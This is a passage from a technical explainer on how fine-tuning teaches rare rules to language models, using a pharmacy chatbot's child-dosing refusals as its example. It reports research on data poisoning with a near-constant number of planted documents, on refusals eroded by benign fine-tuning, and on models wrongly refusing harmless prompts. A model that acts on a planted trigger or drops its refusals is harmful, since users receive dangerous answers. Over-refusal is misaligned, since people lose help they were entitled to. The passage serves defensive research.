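Two of the charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers, appeared in the charter documents but never determined the answer in a fine-tuning example. Baines and colleagues tested these clauses after fine-tuning the models on examples that all favoured the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models almost always followed the other five clauses, with or without the documents.

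The documents helped, but far less than demonstrations did. Part of their effect also came from demonstrations, because about half of the documents worked through specific assignments. With the usual documents and ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the control. When the documents only described the charter, the rate was 37%.

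Fine-tuning can also weaken a rule without contradicting it. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language with eight unusual rules, and then fine-tuned models on programs that used only four of them. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four rules in 75% of the problems designed to test them before fine-tuning, and in 50% after about 1,000 examples. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters fell from 48% to 9%.

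Refusals can fade in the same way. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples, none of which contained a refusal. Afterwards, some models complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as examples whose gradients conflict with safety training, the kind earlier researchers had blamed. If a pharmacy developer teaches the refusals first and then fine-tunes on dosing questions about older patients, the model could therefore stop following the rule, even if no later example gives a dose for a small child.

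### Small sets of refusals

Models can learn to refuse harmful requests from a small number of examples. Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred. A version of their model trained without those examples gave 44 unsafe replies to 50 malicious instructions. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the experiment on newer models with 1,000 refusals. After this training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters refused over 90% of harmful requests, and one with 1.5 billion refused 75%.

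Much smaller sets can repair a model that has already learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues used a few safety examples to restore refusals that fine-tuning on harmless data had broken. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, used a single example, a question about bypassing security checks answered with a two-sentence refusal. They selected it from 256 candidates with an optimisation method and trained on it ten times. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 1.5% of harmful requests, which rose to 95.5% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Training on the single refusal reduced this to zero. Two other models returned to slightly below their original rates of 12% and 24%.

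These repairs probably worked because the models could still detect harmful requests and produce refusals, so the safety examples only had to reconnect the two. Guo and colleagues tracked signs of refusal and compliance through the layers of a damaged model. The refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful answers by 50% without further training.

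In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used this kind of internal signal to choose training examples. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A small classifier used a model's internal state to estimate how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly protected models, the estimate stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They selected the 700 examples with the largest drops from a collection of 40,000 safety examples, or just under 2% (their introduction gives 1.3%).

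| Training examples | Harmful requests answered, 8-billion model | Harmful requests answered, 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% |

This is almost the reverse of training on the easier half of a dataset. In the 700 examples, the model seemed ready to refuse and then complied, so the target refusals probably had high loss, and a filter that keeps low-loss examples would have discarded many of them. However, the comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, which might have worked nearly as well.

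A few refusal examples have a wide effect because the model also refuses similar requests, including harmless ones. After training on 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the models wrongly refused over 20% of such prompts. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, training a model to refuse one prompt raises the chance that it will refuse another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are, and harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous have very similar gradients throughout fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also warns that adding more safety examples doesn't always make a model safer and can cause excessive refusals.

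A few examples can also fail to generalise to requests phrased differently. Bianchi and colleagues found that training a model to refuse questions gave less protection when the same requests were phrased as instructions. If all 20 pharmacy refusals answered direct questions from parents, the model might not apply the rule when someone asked it to write a dosing schedule for a toddler.

### Planted documents

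Security researchers have found a similar sensitivity in pretraining, where the datasets are far larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the largest experiments of this kind up to then in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They planted documents that linked a particular cue to an unwanted behaviour in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models of every size needed nearly the same number of planted documents to learn the behaviour, although the larger models trained on much more clean text. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning.

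The number of planted documents therefore mattered more than their share of the data. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the time needed to learn an isolated refusal depended only on the updates from that refusal. Clean text that never contains the cue doesn't train the model against the planted association, so adding more of it does little to weaken the effect.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the planted behaviour was simple and low-stakes. Earlier work found that more complex behaviours were harder to plant, and the pattern may not hold for them or for larger models. A pharmacy rule is more complex than a fixed cue because the model has to recognise many ways of stating a child's age.

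### Three conditions that separate the results

The experiments in which a few examples decided the behaviour differ from the earlier ones in up to three ways:

- whether the loss or the selection method discounts surprising examples;
- whether the model can easily recognise when the rule applies;
- whether the rest of the data opposes the rule or is silent on it.

None of the experiments on charters, refusals or planted documents used training designed to discount surprising examples. Many of the earlier experiments did, including those in which selection by loss discarded most images from rare classes. A discounting loss would probably also have weakened the effect of the 164 profit-seeking examples. Just before fine-tuning, the charter-trained copy of GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew in 14% of the cases where the policies disagreed. If we treat this as the probability of the target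 answer, each of the 164 examples would start with a weight of 0.86 under the log loss and 0.12 under the linear loss. Ambiguous examples alone lowered the rate to 7%, which would give weights of 0.93 and 0.07. Baines and colleagues did not try another loss, so this prediction is untested.

The same number of examples can have very different effects, depending on what the model can already recognize. A chatbot that already distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones only has to learn a new reply. A planted cue is easy to detect because it is always the same. The charter was harder for the smallest Gemma model, and the word puzzles that training with the linear loss failed to teach required an entirely new skill. A pretrained model can probably already recognize that a 14-month-old is under two, which should help with the pharmacy rule. A rule about combinations of drugs the customer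 mentions in separate messages would be harder.

A few examples can change a model's behaviour even when most of the training data opposes them, though opposing data should make a rare rule harder to learn. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, on documents describing desired values and then on nearly 10,000 replies that applied them. When they tested the model as an independent agent, its rate of harmful behaviour was 6%. The rate rose to 31% when 2% of the replies expressed the opposite values. Without the documents, the same change raised the rate from 44% to 65%, close to the original model's 67%. The contrary replies may mainly have undone recent training, which is probably easier than teaching the model something new. A related model, Qwen3, changed more gradually.

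| Experiment | Discounts surprising examples? | Easy to recognise? | Rest of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues, 2% profit-seeking examples | No | Yes | Silent | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |
| The same study, smallest model, 2% charter examples | No | Apparently not | Silent | Charter-following rose from 9% to 11% |
| The same study, 2% contrary replies | No | Probably | Opposed | Harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% |
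| Bianchi and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | No | Yes, but with false alarms | Mostly silent | Most harmful requests refused |
| Repairs by Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues; selection by Yin and colleagues | No | Yes | Left out | Refusals largely restored |
| Souly and colleagues | No | Yes | Silent | Similar number enough at every model size |
| Rare image classes, Xia and colleagues | Yes | Not at first | Mostly silent | Over four fifths of the rare examples discarded |
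| Word puzzles with the linear loss, Li and colleagues | Yes | No | In agreement | 0% solved, against 35% with the log loss |

The results in the table are therefore compatible. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so the table can't show how much each condition contributes. None of the experiments combines a discounting loss with an easily recognised rule in a language model, the combination that matters most for the pharmacy.

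If a model already separates the age groups, training on the 9,880 correct doses in the pharmacy data doesn't affect whether it learns the rule, so 20 refusals may well be enough to teach it. If the model doesn't yet separate them, training on those doses pushes it away from the rule, and by the earlier calculations a discounting loss makes this effect last longer.

### The price of keeping every rare rule

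A method that learns readily from 164 examples will also learn from them when they are unwanted. If the developer in the dispatch experiment wanted clerks to follow the charter, and someone had slipped in the 164 profit-seeking examples, those examples would probably come to have some of the highest losses in the charter-trained copy. Loss truncation that dropped 2% of the data could then remove most of them and keep charter-following near 90%.

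Suppose the developer adds 164 charter examples to teach the charter to the control copy, which otherwise prefers the cheapest crew. The same program could remove most of these examples too, and charter-following might stay near 37% instead of rising to 77%. The same truncation step that protects the developer's wishes in the first case would then defeat them.

In the pharmacy, 20 mistakes with a shared condition would be more dangerous than the 100 scattered errors. If one annotator had doubled the dose whenever a customer mentioned a particular brand, a model trained the ordinary way might learn that pattern as readily as the refusals. An attacker could also plant the same 20 dialogues. According to the earlier work on backdoors, planted patterns cannot be distinguished from natural ones without assumptions beyond the data.

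Choosing a different loss only changes how the developer trades these risks against each other. With the log loss, the model has a good chance of learning the refusals, but also of learning consistent mistakes. With a loss that discounts surprising examples, it is more likely to miss both. To keep the 20 refusals and still resist the 20 doubled doses, the training program needs a record of which dialogues the developer has checked.

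## Making the training procedure honour chosen examples

The record of which dialogues the developer has checked only has an effect if the training program uses it. The simplest way to use it is to count each checked refusal several times, either by copying it in the dataset or by multiplying its loss by a weight. Ten copies and a weight of 10 change the parameters by the same amount on average.

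### Counting an example more than once

In the earlier group of questions that the model can't yet tell apart, 5% of the targets are refusals. Weighting each refusal multiplies the odds of a refusal by the weight, and the loss then exaggerates the result as before. The table shows the probability of refusing that the model settles on.

| Weight on each refusal | Log loss | a = 0.7 | Linear loss |
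|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 10 | 34% | 11% | 0 |
| 30 | 61% | 82% | 100% |

With the linear loss, any weight below 19 leaves the model's probability of refusing at zero, and any weight above 19 makes it refuse the whole group, including the four-year-olds. Weights are therefore hard to set when the loss discounts surprising examples. They are useless when a selection step has already dropped the refusal, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. If the refusal is copied instead, filters that remove near-duplicates, like the one Fang and colleagues used on their safety questions, would delete nine out of ten copies.

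### Why weights can wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the answers. The same happened when they flipped 5% of the labels, since the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

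The log loss explains much of this. Once the model has learned an example, the example's pull on it shrinks roughly as e^(−z), where z is the score of the target answer. An example with a weight of 10 therefore pulls as hard as an unweighted one whose score is lower by log 10, or 2.3. That difference is large when scores are around 2, but small when they reach 30. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this fading effect formally. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler argument for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, long training with the log loss moves it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Copying an example doesn't change the example's position, so the final boundary stays the same.

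Wang and colleagues propose a loss whose slope shrinks more slowly for examples the model already gets right. With the log loss, a weight of 10 adds 2.3 to the score at which an example's influence on training falls to a given level. With one version of the new loss, it multiplies that score by about 3.2, so the weight still matters late in training. In their experiments, the new loss beat the weighted log loss by up to 9 percentage points. The change affects only well-learned examples. Under the new loss, badly wrong examples keep their full influence, so it doesn't tolerate label errors.

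Other remedies limit what the network can fit. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restores part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. But the effect of a weight then depends on the penalty's strength, which developers usually choose for other reasons. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights when only the last layer is retrained, which leaves too few adjustable parameters to fit every training example.

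For the pharmacy, the early effect matters more than the final one, because developers usually fine-tune BERT, an older language model, for three or four passes. In Byrd and Lipton's test, the answers of the most unevenly weighted versions took more than 100 passes to stabilise. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With equal weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights that compensated for the imbalance, it had progressed evenly on all four by step 70.

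Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, even though weighting the remaining examples did not. By the same logic, writing 180 new refusals should help more than adding nine copies of each existing refusal. The new refusals would also cover more ways of asking, whereas a model can fit the copies by memorising 20 questions.

### Estimating the errors from a trusted set

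A trusted set can do more than supply extra weight. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use one to estimate how annotators confuse the classes. Their gold loss correction works as follows:

1. Train a preliminary network on the untrusted data.
2. For each true class, average this network's predictions over the trusted examples of that class. The averages form a table of how often annotators replace one label with another.
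3. Train a new network. On untrusted examples, pass its predictions through the table before computing the loss, so that it can predict the true label even where the recorded one is wrong. On trusted examples, use the ordinary log loss.

In one experiment, researchers trusted 5% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and changed varying shares of the others in each class to a single wrong class. Averaged over noise levels from 0% to 100%, the error rate was 53.3% with ordinary training, 39.6% with the trusted examples alone and 6.6% with the correction. On short movie reviews, the error rates were 50.2%, 45.4% and 24.9%, respectively.

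The method assumes the trusted examples are a random sample of correct data. A random 5% of the pharmacy dialogues would contain one refusal on average, and none 36% of the time.

Deliberately choosing the 20 refusals creates a different problem. Suppose the trusted set consists of the 20 refusals and 200 checked doses, and the only possible replies are "dose" and "refuse". The preliminary network was trained on no correct refusals, so it might assign "dose" a probability of 99% on the checked doses and 98% on the refusals. The program would then estimate that annotators record 98% of true refusals as doses. On an untrusted dose, the new network's loss would be 0.01 if it predicts a dose with certainty and 0.02 if it predicts a refusal with certainty. The thousands of ordinary doses would therefore barely discourage refusing, and the model could end up refusing to advise on four-year-olds.

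The useful part for the pharmacy is the last step, in which trusted examples keep the ordinary log loss. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute most of their gains to the table, but a developer could keep the exemption without using the table.

### Letting a trusted set choose the weights

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) starts from the conflict at the centre of the pharmacy problem, which is that methods for noisy labels favour examples with low losses, while methods for rare classes favour those with high losses. It concludes that the problem is "inherently ill-defined" without a reference set of correct, representative examples.

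For each batch, their program uses gradients to compare the direction in which each training example would move the parameters with the direction that would most reduce the loss on the trusted set. Each example gets a weight in proportion to how well the two directions agree, or zero if they oppose each other. The program then scales the weights in the batch so that they add up to one. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

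A tiny model shows what this would do to the refusals. It has one parameter that raises the score for refusing on every dosing question and another that raises it only on questions about children under two. It currently gives refusals a probability of 2% on every dosing question. The table shows the weights before scaling.

| Refusals in the trusted set | Refusal, child under two | Mistaken refusal, older child | Ordinary dose |
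|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in a random sample | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| 1.5% | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.174 | 0.078 | 0 |

With a random trusted set, the program ignores the refusals at first. They regain some weight when the model's probability of refusing falls below about 0.4%, because the trusted set then favours more refusals. If the trusted set contains no refusals, they never regain weight.

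With 10% refusals in the trusted set, the real refusals get more than twice the weight of the mistaken ones, but ordinary doses temporarily get no weight. The middle row separates the rule from the mistakes best, though a developer would be unlikely to know the right share in advance. Adding checked doses for two- and three-year-olds to the trusted set would probably help more, since these examples show where the rule stops applying.

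### A loss limit for every example

All these methods influence how much an example counts, but none requires the model to learn it. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) does require this. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a very low loss on one example can compensate for a high loss on another. Feasible Learning accepts a model only if its loss on each training example is at or below a stated limit, and it treats all models that meet these limits as equally good.

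With the log loss, a limit on an example's loss sets a minimum probability for the target reply. A limit of 0.7 requires a probability of at least e^(−0.7), or about 50%. The limit can differ between examples.

The program enforces the limits with one multiplier per example, a number that starts at zero and acts as that example's weight. Whenever it processes an example, it makes two updates:

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + s × (loss − limit))

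new parameters = old parameters − t × (sum of multiplier × gradient of the loss)

Here s and t are step sizes, and the sum covers the examples in the batch. Each time the program visits an example, the multiplier grows if the loss is above its limit and shrinks if the loss is below it. The program ignores the example while the multiplier is zero. An example's weight depends on its whole history, so a refusal that the model keeps getting wrong steadily gains weight.

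### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a refusal has probability p = 1%, so its loss is 4.6 and its score is −4.6. The limit is 0.7, s is 0.1 and t is 1. As in the earlier calculations, the slope of the log loss with respect to the score has size 1 − p. For now, suppose also that no other dialogue affects this refusal.

At the first visit, the multiplier becomes 0 + 0.1 × (4.6 − 0.7) = 0.39. The score rises by 0.39 × 0.99 to −4.21, which lowers the loss to 4.22.

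At the second visit, the multiplier becomes 0.39 + 0.1 × (4.22 − 0.7) = 0.74. The score rises by 0.74 × 0.985 to −3.48, and the loss falls to 3.51.

At the third, the multiplier reaches 1.02, and the refusal now has more weight than in ordinary training.

| Visit | Multiplier | Probability afterwards | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.5% | 4.22 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 3.0% | 3.51 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 7.7% | 2.56 |
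| 4 | 1.21 | 20% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 42% | 0.87 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 61% | 0.50 |

The loss drops below the limit at the sixth visit. At the seventh, the multiplier falls by only 0.02, so the program keeps raising the probability for a while. Ramirez and colleagues describe this overshoot and suggest a more elaborate update rule to reduce it.

The ordinary log loss, with the same t, would also pass the limit at the sixth visit. The multiplier matters when other dialogues push against the refusal. Suppose they lower its score by 0.95 between visits. Under the ordinary log loss, the refusal's push is 1 − p, so the pushes balance at p = 5% and the model stays there. Under Feasible Learning, a refusal at 5% still has a loss of 3.0, so its multiplier keeps growing. The pushes balance only when the loss reaches 0.7, with a multiplier of about 1.9.

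The number of visits matters too. If the developer fine-tunes for three passes, the program visits each refusal three times and stops at a probability of 7.7%. To meet the limit, the developer would need a larger s or extra visits to the refusals.

### What the limits achieved in practice

Ramirez and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a loss limit of 0.51 for each training image, which requires the network to give the correct label a probability of at least 60%. Accuracy on test images was 92%, against 93% for ordinary training. However, some training images exceeded the limit. The highest loss on any training image averaged 5.0 over several runs, about ten times the limit and worse than the 2.4 of ordinary training. The equations push the network towards meeting the limit on each example, but they don't guarantee that a neural network will do so in a finite number of passes, so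 a developer has to check the final losses.

Mislabelled examples get large multipliers as well. In a collection of faces labelled by age, the photographs with the largest multipliers included a very old person, a blurred picture and a person who appeared more than once with different ages. Some of these labels are probably correct, but the conflicting ages for the same person cannot all be. In the pharmacy, a misplaced decimal point with a loss of 4.6 would go through exactly the steps in the table above. If every dialogue had a hard limit, the program would push the model to memorise all 100 errors, so Feasible Learning applied to a whole dataset is close to the opposite of noise-tolerant learning.

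### Letting some limits slip

Sometimes the limits contradict each other, and then the multipliers can grow without end and make training unstable. Ramirez and colleagues therefore also offer a relaxed version in which an example may exceed its limit at a cost proportional to the square of the excess. The multiplier update gets an extra term:

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + s × (loss − limit − old multiplier / α))

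For a fixed loss above the limit, the multiplier settles at α × (loss − limit). With α = 0.1, the multiplier for an error stuck at a loss of 4.6 rises to at most 0.39. In the strict version with s = 0.1, the same error's multiplier would grow by 0.39 at every visit and pass 39 after 100 visits.

This restores some tolerance of errors, and with it some of the danger to rare rules. Suppose every dialogue has a loss limit of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. In the group with 5% refusals, a model that can't separate the ages can't meet the limit for both the doses and the refusals. Under the relaxed version, it refuses about a quarter of the time. The loss is then 0.3 on the doses, not far above their limit, and 1.4 on the refusals. The model mostly follows the majority, as it should if the refusals are mistakes. But it still refuses more often than the 5% it would reach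 under the log loss, because the weight on the refusals keeps growing with their loss. The relaxed version is therefore much less tolerant of errors than a robust loss.

In the age experiment, some photographs appeared twice, labelled with different ages, so no model could meet an error limit of zero. The largest squared error in training was 0.87 with strict limits, 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.30 with the best relaxed setting. The relaxed version also worked when Ramirez and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune two language models on about 13,000 preference pairs.

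| Model and training | Average loss, training | Highest loss, training | Average loss, test | Highest loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary DPO | 0.39 | 3.77 | 0.40 | 3.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, relaxed limits | 0.40 | 2.84 | 0.42 | 2.69 |
| Zephyr-3B, ordinary DPO | 0.27 | 3.35 | 0.40 | 7.42 |
| Zephyr-3B, relaxed limits | 0.32 | 1.37 | 0.46 | 5.35 |

The worst cases improved, but the averages became slightly worse. A DPO loss above 0.69 means the model still gives the labelled preference less than a 50% chance of being correct. For the worst training pair, that probability rose from about 2% to 6% for Llama and from 3% to 25% for Zephyr, so neither model would have learned a rule stated by that pair.

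### Hard limits on marked examples only

Strict limits on every dialogue force the model to learn the mistakes too, but relaxing them all lets it break the rule. The developer can avoid this choice by using the record of which dialogues were checked. Training then minimises a robust loss on the 9,980 unmarked dialogues, subject to a strict limit on the log loss of each of the 20 marked refusals, so only those refusals have multipliers.

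The limit should apply to the log loss, even if the rest of the data uses a different loss. Under the linear loss, a refusal to which the model assigns a 1% probability would need a multiplier 100 times as large to produce the same gradient.

In the group with 5% refusals, a limit of 0.7 forces the model to refuse about half the time while it can't tell the ages apart. This takes a multiplier of 9.4 if the ordinary doses use the linear loss and 18.8 if they use the log loss, because the log loss penalises each further drop in their probability more heavily as they become less likely. A robust loss on the rest of the data therefore makes the limits easier to enforce.

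At that point, each refusal influences the network about five times as strongly as under the plain log loss, which also helps it form a feature that separates children under two from older ones. With that feature, the network can refuse for the younger children and give doses for the older ones, and both kinds of loss fall. Until then, it also refuses unnecessarily for four-year-olds.

Relaxing the limits on the marked examples would weaken this protection. With the linear loss on the doses, the model would settle at a refusal probability of 9% for α = 1, 29% for α = 10 and 46% for α = 100. A developer who is sure the marks are correct should keep the limits strict and treat a multiplier that keeps growing as a warning.

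No published experiment appears to have tested this combination on a language model. The combination also applies the limit to the whole reply, so if the program averages the loss over tokens, the model can meet the limit by predicting the end of the refusal well while still starting most replies with "Give". A separate limit on the first word that distinguishes a refusal from a dose would prevent this.

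### What the theory guarantees for new questions

A model can meet a limit on 20 training questions by memorising them. Constrained learning theory studies when a limit will also hold on new inputs. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) covers limits on individual inputs as well as on averages. It proves that, with enough examples, a learner that meets the limits in training will probably meet them on all but a small share of new inputs of the same kind. Halving that share takes about four times as many examples. In one experiment, predictions of people's income had to stay nearly the same when the recorded gender changed. An unconstrained network changed its prediction for about 8% of the people in the test data, while the constrained network was insensitive to the change for over 99%.

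That first practical guarantee required convex losses, which excludes most of the robust losses. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) extend the theory to many losses that level off, when the limit applies to an average loss. The average loss on new inputs may still exceed the limit, by an amount that shrinks as the number of constraint examples grows. They warn that minority groups can have far too few of these examples.

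Twenty refusals are too few. Suppose the limit on the average refusal loss is 0.7 and no loss can exceed 4.6. Part of the error term reflects the model's complexity and would be large for a language model. Even if that part were zero, the theorem would guarantee, with 95% confidence, only that the average loss on new questions is below about 2.3, which corresponds to a typical refusal probability of 10%. With 2,000 refusals, the loss bound would be 0.86 and the corresponding probability 42%. These are worst-case bounds, and a pretrained model that already understands ages may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

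The theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the best models for the final multipliers obeys the limits, and training may find a different one. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) examines this problem. Without convexity, the multipliers may guarantee only that the average loss of several models meets the limits. If one model has a loss of 0.1 on the refusals and another has a loss of 1.3, their average meets a limit of 0.7, but the second model exceeds it. Some earlier methods therefore choose at random among several models for each prediction. Rahimi and colleagues identify conditions under which a single model can satisfy the limits exactly, given enough data, though they prove this for kernel methods, which are easier to analyse than neural networks.

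All these guarantees apply only to new inputs drawn from the same source as the constraint examples. If one pharmacist wrote all 20 questions in complete sentences, the guarantees do not cover a parent who types "14mo fever how much calpol".

### Keeping the mark through the pipeline

A multiplier applied during training can't protect a dialogue that a filter has already deleted, so the example has to be flagged as protected as soon as the developer approves it. The flag is a field stored with the dialogue, outside the text the model reads, that records which rule the example states and who approved it. Quality, perplexity and duplicate filters may report a protected dialogue to a person, but may not delete, relabel or rewrite it. NASA's ozone software likewise flagged unexpectedly low readings but kept them.

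A program can easily lose flags when it merges datasets, converts dialogues into preference pairs or joins several short dialogues into one long training sequence. Counting the flagged dialogues at every stage is an easy safeguard. If 20 enter a stage and 17 leave it, the pipeline should stop.

During training, the program can log each flagged dialogue's loss and multiplier, and whether the update included that dialogue. Logging 20 dialogues over six passes produces 120 lines. The log below is invented but uses the settings from the worked example.

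| Flagged dialogue | Updates that included it | Final loss | Final multiplier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | The model has learned it |
| B | 0 of 6 | 5.0 | 0 | A selection step dropped it |
| C | 6 of 6 | 4.4 | 2.2 | Something opposes it, or the mark is wrong |

Average loss and overall accuracy would look almost the same in all three cases. With a prior-leaning loss, the log should also include the weight of the first word of the refusal, because that word decides the reply and its weight can be 0.02 even when the total looks acceptable.

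### Who may set the flag

These protections also apply to examples marked by mistake. If a tired pharmacist marks a dialogue that gives ten times the correct dose, filters have to keep it, the robust loss no longer applies to it, and its multiplier grows until the model has learned the dose. An attacker who can mark examples can exploit the same protections with very few dialogues. Checking against the training data can't reveal the mistake, because marks are useful for the information they add from outside that data.

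Chamon and Ribeiro argue that meeting constraints of any kind doesn't necessarily make a model safe or fair, and that the people who choose the constraints can introduce bias through them.

Flagging should therefore be more restricted than adding data. For example, annotators could propose flags, but two pharmacists who did not write the dialogue would have to approve each one. If 1% of flags are wrong, 20 flags have an 18% chance of including at least one mistake, and 2,000 flags would include about 20. A second reviewer who independently catches nine in ten mistakes would reduce those 20 to about two. Independence is hard to achieve, because two reviewers who follow the same faulty guideline will approve the same faulty examples.

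The number of flags also needs a cap. Each team has a reason to flag its own examples, and the more examples get strict limits, the fewer remain under the robust loss. If every dialogue were flagged, the model would again memorise all 100 errors.

The developer also has to withdraw flags when the guidance changes. If pharmacists later approve a paracetamol dose for babies over three months, the developer will flag new dialogues that give it. Some of the old flagged refusals will contradict these dialogues, and the multipliers on both will keep growing unless the developer removes the flags from those refusals.

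## Marks the model can read, rules stated in words, and tests

The model never reads the flags described so far. A developer can also change what the model reads, by visibly marking statements it should trust or by writing out the rule and the reason for it.

### Random tags as signs of reliability

In *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model can learn to trust a mark. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string of letters as an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training examples were questions about the person behind an alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Others were definitions, which linked an alias to a name and contained one of two tags. The tags were also random strings, so the model couldn't know their meaning in advance.

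In the first of two training stages, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia trained on definitions of 2,000 aliases. For 1,000 of them, the definitions had the first tag and named the right person. For the other 1,000, they had the second tag and named the wrong person. The model also trained on five answered questions about each alias, and the answers showed which definitions were right. In the second stage, it trained on definitions of 800 new aliases, 400 with each tag, without any questions about them. These definitions were all correct, so the two groups differed only in their tags.

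The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the questions asked directly for the name behind an alias. The effect appeared in Pythia models with a billion parameters or more. In the GPT-Neo family, only the larger models showed it, and on a harder dataset about books and films only the largest did. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the difference would not have been visible in a log of losses.

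The unreliable tag did not stop the model from learning false definitions. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a wrong definition than on aliases with none, even though the answered questions contradicted those definitions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). The model may learn that the tags mean "is" and "is not", but they object that this wouldn't explain why it learns differently from new examples depending on their tags. Their measurements give some support to an explanation based on gradients. After the first stage, an update on a definition with the reliable tag moved the parameters in a direction more similar to that of an update on the matching questions, so learning the definition also helped with the answers.

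### When the model relies on the mark itself

Adding a tag such as "[RULE]" to the customer's question in each of the 20 refusal dialogues would probably backfire. The tag would predict a refusal perfectly, so the model could learn to refuse whenever the tag appears, and real customers never type it. Once the tag had raised the refusal's probability to 98%, the refusal's weight under the log loss would be only 0.02, leaving little pressure to learn anything about the child's age.

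Jia and Wu (2026) show in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* how strong this dependence can become. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on correctly answered multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always stood beside the right option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. The effect was just as strong with a nonsense word in place of "Reward", and an instruction to ignore the scores barely reduced it.

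Without the scores, the models still answered 72% to 78% of these questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. But on school mathematics questions, their accuracy without the scores was only 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with scores that were right half the time. The mathematics result is more worrying for a new rule, because a model that has never learned the rule has no other knowledge to rely on when the tag is missing.

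Putting the tag after the refusal would prevent the tag from revealing the answer. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag last, the effect was weak on ordinary questions and absent on questions that asked for the name.

Familiar signs of authority may not help much either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that asserted false facts and cited real institutions, fictional ones or none. The models absorbed the facts about equally well in all three cases, and clear, consistent repetition mattered much more. Unlike with the tags, no earlier examples had taught the models that documents citing real institutions were more useful.

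Models also make poor use of reliability statements in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option questions along with advice from a predictor. The predictor was described as correct 25% of the time and otherwise choosing at random among the wrong options, so its advice carried no information. Both models still shifted substantially towards the advice. They did so even when the stated reliability was 0%, so the recommended option was certainly wrong.

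### What a tag for rules would need

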